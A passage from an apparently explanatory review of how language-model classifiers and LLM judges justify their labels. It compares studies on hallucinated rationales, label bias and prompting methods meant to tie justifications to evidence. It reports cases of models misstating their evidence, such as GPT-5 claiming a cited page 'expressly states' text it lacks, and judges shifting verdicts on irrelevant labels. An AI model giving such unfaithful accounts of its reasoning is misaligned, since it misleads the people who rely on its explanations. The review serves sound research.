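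Some evidence suggests that this is risky. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that one-sided arguments moved models' answers towards the side argued for, across various polemic questions with two possible answers. Models also tend to answer "yes" too often when they decide whether a legal concept applies. In *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B answered "yes" to 86% of such questions in zero-shot use, although "yes" was right for only 67%. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), ten models looked for implicit legal citations in French court decisions. The correct share of "yes" answers was 44%, but the models' shares ranged from 22% to 96%, and most were too high. Those cases were unusually hard, because the researchers had used OpenAI's o3 to filter them. Still, asking for an argument in favour could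 push a model with this tendency further towards "yes".

A one-sided justification can mislead even when every detail in it is accurate. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, asked small models that process images whether a picture would persuade people of a message such as "Make coffee at home". One model answered yes and correctly pointed to a coffee machine in the picture, though human raters had found the picture unpersuasive. The model had cited the evidence for its label and ignored everything else.

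GPT-4 did not always follow Allen's prompt, however. For the brown dwarf that Wikidata lists as a planet, GPT-4 wrote that the definition could not support such an argument. Across all six definitions, it answered "positive" in only 11 of 300 cases that Wikidata counted as negative, so the prompt's wording did little visible harm to the labels. The wording's effect on the justifications is unknown because Allen did not test a neutral version for comparison.

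### Eighteen errors

Allen took 50 planets and 50 other substellar objects from Wikidata. For "woman", the 50 positive cases were people whose Wikidata entry gave their gender as female or trans woman, and the 50 negative cases were men, trans men and non-binary people.

One definition of each concept came from the Oxford English Dictionary. The other two definitions of "planet" were a draft and the final text from the 2006 assembly of the International Astronomical Union (IAU). For "woman", Allen also used a definition by the philosopher Sally Haslanger, which refers to social subordination, and one from Homosaurus, a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms.

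| Concept | Definition | Kappa | Positives missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | Oxford English Dictionary | 0.92 | 1 | 3 |
| Planet | IAU draft, 16 August 2006 | 0.94 | 1 | 2 |
| Planet | IAU final text, 24 August 2006 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| Woman | Oxford English Dictionary | 0.92 | 2 | 2 |
| Woman | Haslanger | 0.94 | 2 | 1 |
| Woman | Homosaurus | 0.96 | 0 | 2 |

The 18 errors involve only ten entities, because the same entity could produce errors under several definitions. Allen attributed six of the errors to GPT-4 rather than Wikidata. These six include all three hallucinated justifications. Three of the six had labels that did not follow from their justifications, and two had both faults.

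Allen counted only incorrect reasoning and false assertions as hallucination, not every claim the input does not support. One of the 12 errors blamed on Wikidata concerned a voice actress whom GPT-4 had labelled a woman. Its justification cited the pronoun "her" in the description, which is fair evidence, but also said that she had played female characters. The description lists only the characters' names, so GPT-4 must have recalled or guessed their gender. Allen recorded no hallucination here, and the claim may well be true, but the input does not support it.

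### A misapplied definition

The case that Allen examined most closely is that of Waltraud Klasnic. The description says that she is an Austrian politician, "née Tschiltsch", who was *Landeshauptfrau* (governor) of Styria from 1996 until 2005. GPT-4 had to apply Haslanger's definition, which has three conditions, roughly as follows:

1. People regularly observe or imagine the person to have bodily features that they take as evidence of a female role in reproduction.
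2. In the dominant ideology of the person's society, these features mark the person as someone who ought to occupy a subordinate position.
3. Meeting the first two conditions plays a part in the person's systematic subordination.

GPT-4 wrote that Klasnic's governorship implied recognition in a significant role, and that she therefore probably met the second condition. This reverses the condition, which concerns subordinate positions, and high office is hardly evidence of one. GPT-4 then wrote that the description contained nothing about her bodily features or subordination and so could not show she was a woman, and it answered "negative". Allen classed the misreading as a hallucination and added that GPT-4 had missed two linguistic cues, "née" and the feminine ending of *Landeshauptfrau*.

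GPT-4 chose the wrong label, "negative", because information was missing. The misreading counted in favour of "positive", since GPT-4 treated the second condition as met. GPT-4's reasoning about the missing information is hard to fault, because the two cues suggest that Klasnic is a woman in the ordinary sense but don't indicate whether she is subordinated, and the second prompt requires "negative" when information is missing.

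This raises doubt about the labels Allen counted as correct. Under Haslanger's definition, GPT-4 answered "positive" for 48 of the 50 women. Wikipedia summaries rarely mention how others perceive a person's body or whether the person suffers systematic subordination, so many of those 48 justifications probably relied on facts missing from the description. Allen, who did the error analysis alone, does not report checking these justifications.

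### Changing the definition

Zero-shot classification is practical because users can change what the classifier looks for by editing a paragraph. The IAU's draft allowed a planet to orbit any star. Eight days later, the final text required a planet to orbit the Sun and to have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Allen could switch between the two definitions by replacing the text in the prompt. The classifier's arguments can also help users find which part of a definition needs work. For example, GPT-4 read "the Sun" literally in its argument about the brown dwarf, which drew attention to wording that Allen calls problematic.

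Such edits can also repair a classifier that does badly at first. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) tests a zero-shot model in place of the methods of 24 published papers and looks for a cause for each of the 34 test sets on which the model fell short. One possible cause is that the human annotators followed conventions that the prompt did not mention. The paper accepts this explanation if, for instance, adding the convention to the questions recovers accuracy. An edit is less likely to help with another possible cause, a set of 100 or more labels.

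Allen's results suggest, though, that GPT-4 relied on what it had already learned about planets to classify most of the entities. Only eight known planets orbit the Sun, so at least 41 of the 50 entities that Wikidata listed as planets should have changed from "positive" to "negative" when the final IAU text replaced the draft, but none did. GPT-4 labelled 49 of the 50 "positive" under both texts, and the one exception was the brown dwarf. The edit did change the label of 1998 SN165, a body beyond Neptune, from "positive" to "negative".

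The output for those 41 or more entities must therefore contain an error. The model may have ignored the condition about the Sun or invented an orbit in its justification. Or the justification may have been correct and contradicted the label. These errors could not show up in the kappa of 0.96, because Wikidata's labels stayed the same whichever definition was in the prompt. Anyone who edits a definition should test it on a few cases whose labels ought to change.

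### A larger test

Allen and Groth (2024), in *Evaluating Class Membership Relations in Knowledge Graphs using Large Language Models*, applied the two-step method to 39 randomly chosen classes, 20 from Wikidata and 19 from CaLiGraph, a database that a program extracts from Wikipedia. Each class had 20 positive examples and up to 20 negative ones. The best of seven models, a 2024 version of GPT-4, reached a macro F1 of 0.823 on Wikidata and 0.889 on CaLiGraph, with kappas of 0.66 and 0.79. The abstract gives slightly higher F1 scores, which match the paper's AUC figures. These results are clearly worse than those for "planet" and "woman". Weaker models did far worse, with F1 falling to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma model on CaLiGraph.

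One of the two authors then went through the 213 labels on which GPT-4 disagreed with the databases and assigned a cause to each.

| Cause | Wikidata | CaLiGraph | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description lacked the necessary information | 34 | 28 | 62 (29.1%) |
| Database omitted a true membership | 15 | 19 | 34 (16.0%) |
| Database asserted a false membership | 33 | 20 | 53 (24.9%) |
| Model hallucinated or misread the definition or description | 54 | 10 | 64 (30.0%) |

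The 30% covers only cases where GPT-4 disagreed with the databases, and it combines hallucination with misreading, so it is not a hallucination rate. The annotator assigned these causes by asking why the label was wrong. GPT-4 also produced more than 1,300 labels that agreed with the databases. Allen and Groth say that future work should examine those too and evaluate whether the justifications are sound.

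The model produced 140 false negatives and 73 false positives. If it had tended to justify including entities that did not belong to the class, false positives would have outnumbered false negatives. Missing information may explain part of the imbalance, since some Wikidata descriptions contained only the entity's name.

A justification is also more likely to be wrong when the description leaves out the deciding fact, because models are worse at detecting missing evidence than contradictions. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested this with claims about legal decisions. Models wrongly classified as "supported" 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it did not mention. For GLM-4.7, the shares were 1.2% and 9.6%.

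Hallucination is a greater problem when the model must recall its evidence. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), o3 wrote exam essays zero-shot, and an annotator judged 236 of its 681 references to laws and precedents (34.7%) to be hallucinated. Writing essays is not classification, but a classifier would also have to recall the law if a moderator's prompt named it without quoting it.

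### Evidence selected by models and by people

One way to prevent invented evidence is to ask the model to select words from the text. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compares such selections with those of human annotators. A later revision covers four open models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral), all used zero-shot. For most tasks, the model first gave a label and then, if the label was correct, selected the words that supported it. This is almost the reverse of Allen's choice to look only at errors.

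| Task | Macro F1 of the labels | Kappa between model's and people's words |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of English film reviews | 0.98 to 1.00 | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Signs of physical and sexual violence in news about forced labour | 0.65 to 0.76 | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| Signs of abuse of vulnerability in the same news | 0.25 to 0.57 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Checking climate claims against Wikipedia | 0.24 to 0.45 | 0.12 to 0.24 |

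Models and people agreed most when the evidence was a few obvious words. News articles about violence usually contain words such as "sexual" or "abuse", while vulnerability may only be implied. The low agreement on climate claims is partly due to the task itself, since even the three human annotators had a kappa of only 0.36 with one another.

Models with better labels did not always select evidence more like people's. Gemma 3 had the worst label score on abuse of vulnerability, at 0.25, but its word selections agreed best with people's across the datasets.

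Brandl and Eberle also masked the selected words in the reviews and news articles and measured how far the probability of the correct label fell. The first few words the models selected were at least as influential as those people selected. This is more encouraging than the masking results of Madsen and colleagues, but it depended on masking the most influential words first, and the effect was weaker in random order. A list of words also doesn't show how a model applies a definition to the facts, which is the step where GPT-4 failed in the Klasnic case.

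### Justifications behind correct labels

Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, asked models to decide whether a text came from a person or a language model and to explain their answer. Three annotators, all students who co-wrote the paper, judged the explanations for 100 texts of each kind, whether the model's label was correct or wrong. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.84).

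| Model | Faulty explanations, correct label | Faulty explanations, wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 of 142 (35%) | 48 of 58 (83%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 of 116 (38%) | 67 of 84 (80%) |
| Qwen2-72B | 43 of 129 (33%) | 57 of 71 (80%) |

About a third of the correct labels had a faulty explanation. Checking only the explanations for incorrect labels, as Allen did, would have missed 50 of GPT-4o's 98 faulty explanations.

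Few of the faults were hallucinations as Ji and colleagues use the term, meaning explanations that cite features the text does not have. Hallucinations made up 2% of the faulty explanations for correct labels with GPT-4o and 6% with the other two models. For wrong labels, the shares were 10% to 19%. Most of the other faults were weak evidence, such as the claim that technical vocabulary indicates machine-written text. These claims describe the text correctly but rely on a rule that neither the text nor the prompt supports, so the hallucination count would be higher under a stricter standard. When the models could also answer "undecided", the share of faulty explanations fell by 13.3%. Allen's prompt did not offer this option and assigned every unclear case to "negative".

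More recent studies cover every justification but use language models as raters. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of the model Qwen2.5-VL on four sets of memes. Without extra training, the models wrote a justification and then labelled each meme harmful or benign. Another model split the justifications into individual visual claims and checked each against the image. Depending on the set and the model's size, 19% to 31% of the claims were unsupported, and the larger model did slightly worse on all four sets. The models sometimes correctly labelled a meme harmful but gave the wrong reason, such as one that named the wrong target. On one set, a method with additional reasoning steps raised the smaller model's labelling accuracy from 66.4% to 72.0% but lowered the share of supported claims in its justifications from 73.3% to 63.9%.

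In the persuasion study, Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra rate whole justifications, whether or not the label was right. For four small models without further training, it rated 61.5% as grounded on average. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because GPT-6 Astra was stricter than people in a separate check of 300 justifications, accepting 247 while people accepted 271.

None of these studies had people check the justifications a current model gives for correct labels when it classifies text by a written definition. Ji and colleagues used human annotators, but their models are now old and their prompts contained no definition. The two studies from 2026 tested small or older models on images, where some hallucinations come from misperceiving the picture, so the rates they found may not apply to text.

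## Instructions that tie the justification to evidence

Allen told GPT-4 to use only the supplied definition, but it still reversed one of Haslanger's conditions. A prompt can also ask for evidence in a form that a reader or a program can check. The table shows six possible additions to the prompt for the parcel message, none of which needs solved examples or further training.

| Addition | Example wording | Fault it should prevent |
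|---|---|---|
| Codebook | "A dented box counts as a delivery complaint unless the customer asks for money back." | Misapplying the definition |
| Restriction to the supplied text | "Use only the message and the two definitions." | Relying on outside knowledge |
| Quotation | "Copy the words that support your label." | Inventing evidence |
| Separate criteria | "Does the customer report a problem? Does the customer ask for money back?" | Skipping a condition |
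| Permission to abstain | "Answer 'unclear' if the message fits neither definition." | Filling a gap with a guess |
| Verification | "Check that the message contains what you claim." | Letting an unsupported claim through |

### Codebooks

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses codebooks to classify texts from political science studies. Each codebook gives a short definition, some keywords, and rules for clear inclusions, clear exclusions and tricky cases. The shop could use a tricky-case rule to settle whether a parcel that arrives at 11 p.m. on the promised day is late.

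A codebook does not always improve the labels. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that listed only the category names with prompts that included the codebook. It scored them by weighted F1, an average in which larger categories count for more.

| Texts | Mistral 7B, names only | Mistral 7B, codebook | Llama 3.3 70B, names only | Llama 3.3 70B, codebook |
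|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence in Pakistan | 0.449 | 0.548 | 0.591 | 0.704 |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 0.394 | 0.404 | 0.443 | 0.485 |
| Protests in the United States | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.664 | 0.652 |

The protest categories have names such as "rally" and "march", which may already tell a model most of what it needs.

Mishra and colleagues also attached each definition to the wrong label. In the shop's case, the prompt would define "refund request" as a report of a late or damaged parcel, and a model that followed the prompt would label the parcel message a refund request. Mistral 7B followed the swapped definitions for 11% of the protest texts, 13% of the violence texts and 3% of the manifesto sentences. It more often gave the original label (56%, 21% and 30%), and most of its other answers matched neither label.

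This fits with Allen's result, in which planets kept their labels after the definition changed. But the test is severe, because a human annotator who read such a definition might suspect a typing error. It also doesn't measure how models handle a small change to a category's boundary. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) includes a similar swap and an easier test, which gives the model a definition word for word and checks that it returns the matching label. Anyone with a codebook can run the easier test without labelled data.

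These experiments scored labels, but they also matter for justifications. If a model picks "delivery complaint" because of the label's name and then cites its definition, the justification can be grounded in the definition but unfaithful to the model's reason for choosing the label.

Errors can also come from the codebook. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) found errors that recurred across models on the same documents, and attributes them to the codebook or the reference labels rather than to any one model. In a set of 172 documents, narrowing one category's definition raised precision for that category without lowering recall. Such edits need testing against labelled examples. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 20 people revised their prompts without reference labels. After four or more rounds, only nine had improved accuracy.

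### Restricting the model to the supplied text

*Explainable Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* (Serafeimidi, 2025) tested eight prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The models labelled 350 claims about numbers and 150 claims that required combining several sources. Seven prompts told the model to rely solely on the evidence. The eighth gave the claim and the evidence, asked "Thoughts?" and specified the answer format.

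An LLM judge rated how well each explanation matched the evidence, on a scale from 1 to 5. On the numerical claims, the minimal prompt received the highest rating with both models, 4.46 and 4.25. It was also rated highest with GPT-4o-mini on the harder claims, though most of the differences were tiny. The restriction therefore had no visible benefit. However, the prompts differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the restriction's effect. A model given the evidence may also rely on it without being told to.

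The restriction also failed to stop a misleading hint from influencing the answers. Serafeimidi added "This claim is considered False" to the prompts, even for claims that were not false. With most of these prompts, GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered "False" for 47% to 73% of the numerical claims, though some of these errors would have occurred without the hint. The explanations' ratings hardly changed, staying around 4.3 to 4.5 even for prompts where the model gave the wrong label more than half the time. Either the models found real evidence for wrong labels, or the judge overlooked unsupported claims.

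One prompt that was robust to the hint broke each claim into questions, had the model answer them from the evidence, and then asked for a label in a second call. The second call omitted the hint, which may explain the robustness better than the questions do. The prompt also produced the lowest accuracy and the lowest ratings on the numerical claims.

### Quotations

A program can confirm that a quotation is real but not that it is relevant, as with the paragraph numbers that Raina and colleagues checked. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) gives a made-up example in which a comment uses a swear word to praise a restaurant's barbecue, and a model labels the comment a personal attack. A moderator may accept a justification that only mentions the swear word, but one that quotes the whole comment lets the moderator see that the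 label is wrong, although the quotation is real.

Elbakian and Carton tested quotation on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 300 items from each of five datasets. Their prompts also contained four or six solved examples. When the models had to quote before giving a label, they failed to return any real quotation for fewer than 5% of the items in most datasets, but on long scientific articles GPT-4 failed for 40% and Gemini for 25%.

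Compared with few-shot prompts that asked only for a label, quoting first raised GPT-4's accuracy on the scientific articles from 80.9% to 88.8% and on health claims from 73.3% to 78.3%. On personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, it lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 74.3%.

Most of the quotations given for wrong labels did appear in the text but were irrelevant. On the Wikipedia comments, 85% of the evidence GPT-4 quoted for correct labels matched what human annotators had marked, compared with 18% for wrong labels. Part of this gap comes from how matches are counted, because annotators marked no evidence in harmless comments, so any quotation from one counts as a mistake.

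*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) found the same weakness in clinical claims whose quotations had passed an exact-match check. Another model judged whether the quotations supported the claims:

| Model | Claims supported, strict standard | Claims supported, lenient standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.0% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.4% | 99.5% |

Longer claims tended to be supported less often. For GPT-5.4 mini, strict support fell from 77% for claims under 25 words to 52% for those of 35 words or more. A long sentence usually makes several assertions, and one quotation may cover only some of them.

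Stricter quoting rules can also have a drawback. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) tried two strategies that helped models identify the right evidence but made the citations fit their claims less closely.

### Passages marked by models and by people

A better test compares the passages a model selects with those that people selected. In *Fine Grained Evaluation of LLMs-as-Judges*, Saha and Mitra (2026) used Wikipedia articles in which human assessors had highlighted all and only the text relevant to a search query. The 2009 collection had 4,858 relevant articles and the 2010 collection had 5,471. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini were given six solved examples and then marked passages. In a separate zero-shot prompt, they labelled whole articles as relevant or not.

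| Result on the 2009 collection | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant articles labelled relevant | 90% | 61% |
| Precision (share of marked text that people also marked) | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Recall (share of people's marked text that the model found) | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The precision and recall figures come from the set of examples that gave each model its highest precision. Llama's recall looks respectable mainly because it marked so much text. With those examples, it marked more than half of the article in 81% of cases, and marking everything would give perfect recall. Both models had more trouble when the relevant text was scattered over several passages.

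Llama's 90% on the labels is misleading too, because Llama often answered "relevant" even when an article was not. It gave that label to 70% of the irrelevant articles that search systems had ranked highest. Saha and Mitra asked the models to mark passages only in articles that people considered relevant, so the results do not show what Llama would have marked in the others. Because the labels came from a separate prompt, the passages are not evidence of why a model chose its label.

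### Separate criteria

If a model has to answer a question about each condition, a reader can see whether it skipped one, but the answers must still lead to the right overall judgement. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used four models to compare several ways of scoring texts, and measured agreement with human scores by a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

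For all four models, scoring each trait of an essay separately agreed better with people than giving a single overall score. The largest gain was for Llama 3.1 8B, where agreement rose from 0.20 to 0.42. On summaries, scoring traits separately reduced agreement for three of the four models, and for Llama 3.1 70B it fell from 0.43 to 0.16. People may not judge a summary's overall quality by averaging its traits.

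Hong and colleagues' own method, RULERS, has three stages. First, a model turns the scoring guide into a checklist that stays the same for every text. The judge then answers each item and cites evidence, and a program checks the citations where it can. Finally, a statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the answers into a score. On essays, agreement rose to between 0.68 and 0.72. The competing methods had no such conversion in this comparison, so the prompt alone cannot explain the gain, although Hong and colleagues report that the conversion alone does not explain it either. On summaries, RULERS scored 0.21 with Llama 3.1 8B, below the 0.26 of a plain checklist. These figures measure the scores and not the citations.

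### Permission to abstain

A model that has to choose a label may invent evidence for it. Ji and colleagues found fewer faulty explanations when their models could answer "undecided". But a model with this option may abstain on cases it could have labelled correctly.

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 logic problems whose conclusions were either true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano did worst, with its accuracy falling from 61.9% to 23.2% on one of the two problem sets. Adding the option made little difference on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects.

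Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model's output described using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained, the models answered about 66% correctly. The researchers conclude that the option itself, rather than genuine uncertainty, triggers abstention.

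That conclusion seems too strong. Guessing would be right half the time, so a model that could reliably answer a third of the questions and guessed the rest would also score about 66%. Many of the abstentions may therefore have been reasonable, and a model that can't work out the answer could well pick whatever spare option it is given.

More worryingly, when Ling and colleagues used another model to read the written reasoning, it found that the reasoning had reached the correct answer in 40.6% of the abstentions. In those cases the label "Unknown" did not follow from the reasoning. Anyone who adds an "unclear" option should therefore test it on messages that people find easy to classify and read the justifications for any that the model labels unclear.

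### Verification

A model can check its justification in a later call or as part of the original task. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models generally fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and may make it worse. Chain-of-Verification, which has reduced hallucination, is designed to make the check more independent. The model drafts an answer, plans questions about it, answers them independently and then revises the draft. For the parcel message, a separate call could include the question "Does the customer request money back?" but leave out the justification.

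A model that is shown a claim can fail to check it against the evidence. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a first design that gave a model a video frame and a claim, then asked whether the image supported the claim. The model rejected none of 40 claims, though some were deliberately false. One claim was that the car in the video was blue. The frame came from an animated film and contained no car, but the model answered yes and repeated the claim as its reason.

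In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested verification instructions in a task that already required a label and a justification. Fourteen model configurations read a passage from a legal document and the page it cited, then decided whether the page supported the passage. In the hardest cases, Verma changed only the page number, so the new page came from the right court case but usually discussed something else. The models caught 37% to 61% of these errors in court opinions.

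In one example, the passage quoted a principle about reading statements in context, while the cited page discussed competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported it with a sentence that was not on the page. About two-thirds of the GPT-5 misses that Verma examined had a similar justification, in which GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something it does not.

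Verma then told the models to check that quoted words appear on the page, to look for support rather than a shared topic, and not to write "expressly states" unless the page contains those words or a close paraphrase. The new prompt also included a worked example of a wrong page, so the results may not be due to the instructions alone.

| Model, on court opinions | Wrong pages caught, before | Wrong pages caught, after | Valid citations rejected, before | Valid citations rejected, after |
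|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 68.8% | 11.6% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 73.2% | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 77.9% | 11.9% | 36.4% |

Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more sceptical overall, but not more selective. That conclusion is too harsh for most of the models. On court opinions, the prompt raised the share of errors caught by more percentage points than the share of valid citations rejected for 13 of the 14 models, all except Gemini 2.5 Flash.

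Whether the new prompt is worth using depends on how common errors are. If 50 of 1,000 citations had the wrong page, GPT-5 would catch about seven more of them with the new prompt but would also reject about 50 more valid citations. The scores measure only the labels, so they do not show whether the models invented fewer quotations.

### Proof-Before-Preference

Proof-Before-Preference combines quotations, separate criteria and permission to answer "tie". Tapwal, Kumar and Maple designed it in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) for LLM judges that compare two summaries of the same document. They wanted to test whether irrelevant information in the prompt changes a judge's verdict and explanation.

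They built a set of 1,000 summaries on subjects from business to mathematics. For most tests, one language model wrote both summaries in a pair as paraphrases with the same content, which left little reason to prefer either. Two people each compared 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. Five small open models then judged the pairs under five conditions:

- Blind: the judge sees no information about who wrote the summaries.
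- True label: summary 1 carries the label "LLM" and summary 2 the label "TradML", for a traditional program that extracts sentences. (For the paraphrases, the second label is false.)
- Flipped label: the two labels change places.
- Placebo badge: the summaries carry credible-looking badges that contain no useful information.
- Reveal after: the judge decides with flipped labels, then sees the true ones and can revise its verdict.

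The baseline prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation. A structured prompt told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Proof-Before-Preference uses the same four criteria in three steps:

1. The judge writes a note on each criterion for each summary and quotes the passages that support it, without giving a verdict.
2. The notes are now locked. The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5, using only the notes.
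3. The judge combines the scores into a ranking and writes a justification that refers to the notes.

This is a strict form of explain-then-predict. For the parcel message, the model would first quote "came two days late" as a reported problem and note that the message contains no request for money back. If it then chose "refund request", it could not add a demand for money to justify that label.

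To measure changes in the verdict, Tapwal and colleagues compare the share of verdicts for the summary that the label favours with its share in the blind condition:

label-directed shift = max(0, share with the label − share when blind)

A second score divides this shift by the total movement towards either summary or a tie. That score can reach 1 even if only a few verdicts change, so the raw counts are more informative. The table shows how many times each judge chose summary 1 in 1,000 comparisons.

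| Judge | Baseline, blind | Baseline, true label | Baseline, flipped label | Baseline, placebo | Proof-Before-Preference, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 | 34 to 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 | 37 to 44 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90 to 97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 | 58 to 68 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 | 50 to 54 |

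With the baseline prompt, the judges never answered "tie", and labels or badges changed many of their verdicts. With Proof-Before-Preference, they answered "tie" in 816 to 937 cases in every condition. With the structured prompt, they answered "tie" in 710 to 840 cases when blind but in only 76 to 215 when they saw true labels, so naming the criteria was not enough to keep the verdicts stable. After the reveal, the judges revised 76% to 85% of their verdicts with the baseline prompt, 76% to 82% with the structured prompt and 5% to 22% with Proof-Before-Preference.

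The results with flipped labels are hard to interpret. If the judges had favoured whichever summary was labelled "LLM", swapping the labels should have moved their choices to summary 2. With the baseline prompt, they still chose summary 1 at least 750 times in 1,000. The paper calls this negligible anchoring on the labels in one place and strong anchoring in another. The counts show that adding labels changed the verdicts, but not that the judges treated the labels as true.

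To compare justifications, Tapwal and colleagues took the pairs on which the verdict stayed the same and converted each explanation into a vector of numbers representing its meaning. They measured the change between two explanations as (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity of their vectors, so 0 means no change and 1 means the greatest possible change. They also counted explanations whose wording was closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other label. Such explanations made up about 43% of the total for Mistral, 25% to 35% for Llama and at most 10% for the other three.

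The average change was 0.75 to 0.81, which Tapwal and colleagues interpret as substantial rewriting. But by their formula, a change of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, which is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. Their figures were more believable in tests where they added redundant text to one summary. The explanations then changed by 0.08 to 0.11 with Proof-Before-Preference, 0.14 to 0.18 with the baseline and 0.22 to 0.28 with the structured prompt. The share of explanations that echoed the added cue was 15% to 26% with Proof-Before-Preference, 30% to 55% with the baseline and 48% to 70% with the structured prompt.

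Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only summarisation, ran each test once, and report neither confidence intervals nor measured costs. The many ties are also a problem, because a judge that always answered "tie" would be perfectly stable and, on these pairs, would usually agree with people. In a separate test, the judges almost always preferred a language model's summary to an extracted one, but the paper does not break this result down by prompt, so it is unclear how well Proof-Before-Preference detects real differences.

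Stability also does not show that a justification is grounded. Tapwal and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation, and they do not report whether the locked quotations support the notes. A model that gave the justification "The customer wants their money back" for the parcel message under all five conditions would pass every stability test.

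## Few-shot examples: what they teach and what they do not

A prompt can demonstrate a sound justification as well as describe one. The shop's two solved examples, about an order left in the rain and a kettle of the wrong colour, include justifications such as "The customer reports that the courier left the order in the rain."

These examples can teach a model to write its justification as one sentence that starts with "The customer" and restates the deciding fact. Examples can also show which label to use when the definitions leave it unclear. "My parcel came late and I want my money back" fits both definitions, so the shop could add it as an example with the label "refund request". But no example contains information about the next message, so the model can follow the format perfectly and still state something false.

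### Better format, similar reasoning

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* illustrates this difference. Legal experts commented on 104 of the study's 189 essays. They complained about format, such as bullet-point fragments, in 10 of 36 comments on zero-shot essays but in only 2 of 32 on essays written after the model was given sample answers. Complaints that the model applied the law poorly to the facts fell much less, from 13 of 36 to 10 of 32.

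Examples can also change which evidence a model looks for. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, asked two small models to predict from health records whether a person would receive a dementia diagnosis within five years. Adding five worked examples by GPT-5.4 raised the average AUROC from 0.563 to 0.648. The justifications of one model, Qwen3-8B, also changed:

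| Content of the justification | Without examples | With five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Results of cognitive tests | 70% | 99% |
| Neurological signs or delirium | 13% | 80% |
| Caveats about other illnesses | 1% | 40% |

These figures come from a keyword search, which counts "the record contains no delirium" the same as an invented case of delirium. A clinical expert checked a sample of justifications against the records, but only ones written as training material, not those Qwen3-8B wrote after seeing the examples. The examples clearly taught the model what to discuss, but it is unknown whether its statements were true.

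### Copied details

Suppose the model now labels the parcel message "delivery complaint" and writes, "The customer reports that the courier brought the parcel two days late." The label is right and the sentence sounds reasonable, but the message does not mention a courier. The customer may have collected the parcel from a locker. The model has taken the word "courier" from the first example.

When the prompt contains a set of examples D, the model samples its justification j for input x from p(j | D, x) instead of p(j | x). An example containing "courier" can therefore make that word more probable after "The customer reports that the". The model does not store evidence separately from text that only demonstrates the format, because both are tokens in the same prompt.

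Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a test that separates copying from following definitions. Each prompt defines four endings for made-up words, for example "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then gives three combinations:

- small, one: gib-il-um
- small, many: vok-il-nak
- big, one: zud-or-um

The model has to produce the "big, many" form of the new word "wug". According to the definitions, this is "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the ending of the closest example writes "wug-or-um" instead, which is the form for one big thing.

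Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of these two answers in 17 open models. Six gave the copied answer at least 70% of the combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the difference, because Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the definitions. Removing the closest example made the copied answer less probable, while removing unrelated lines had little effect.

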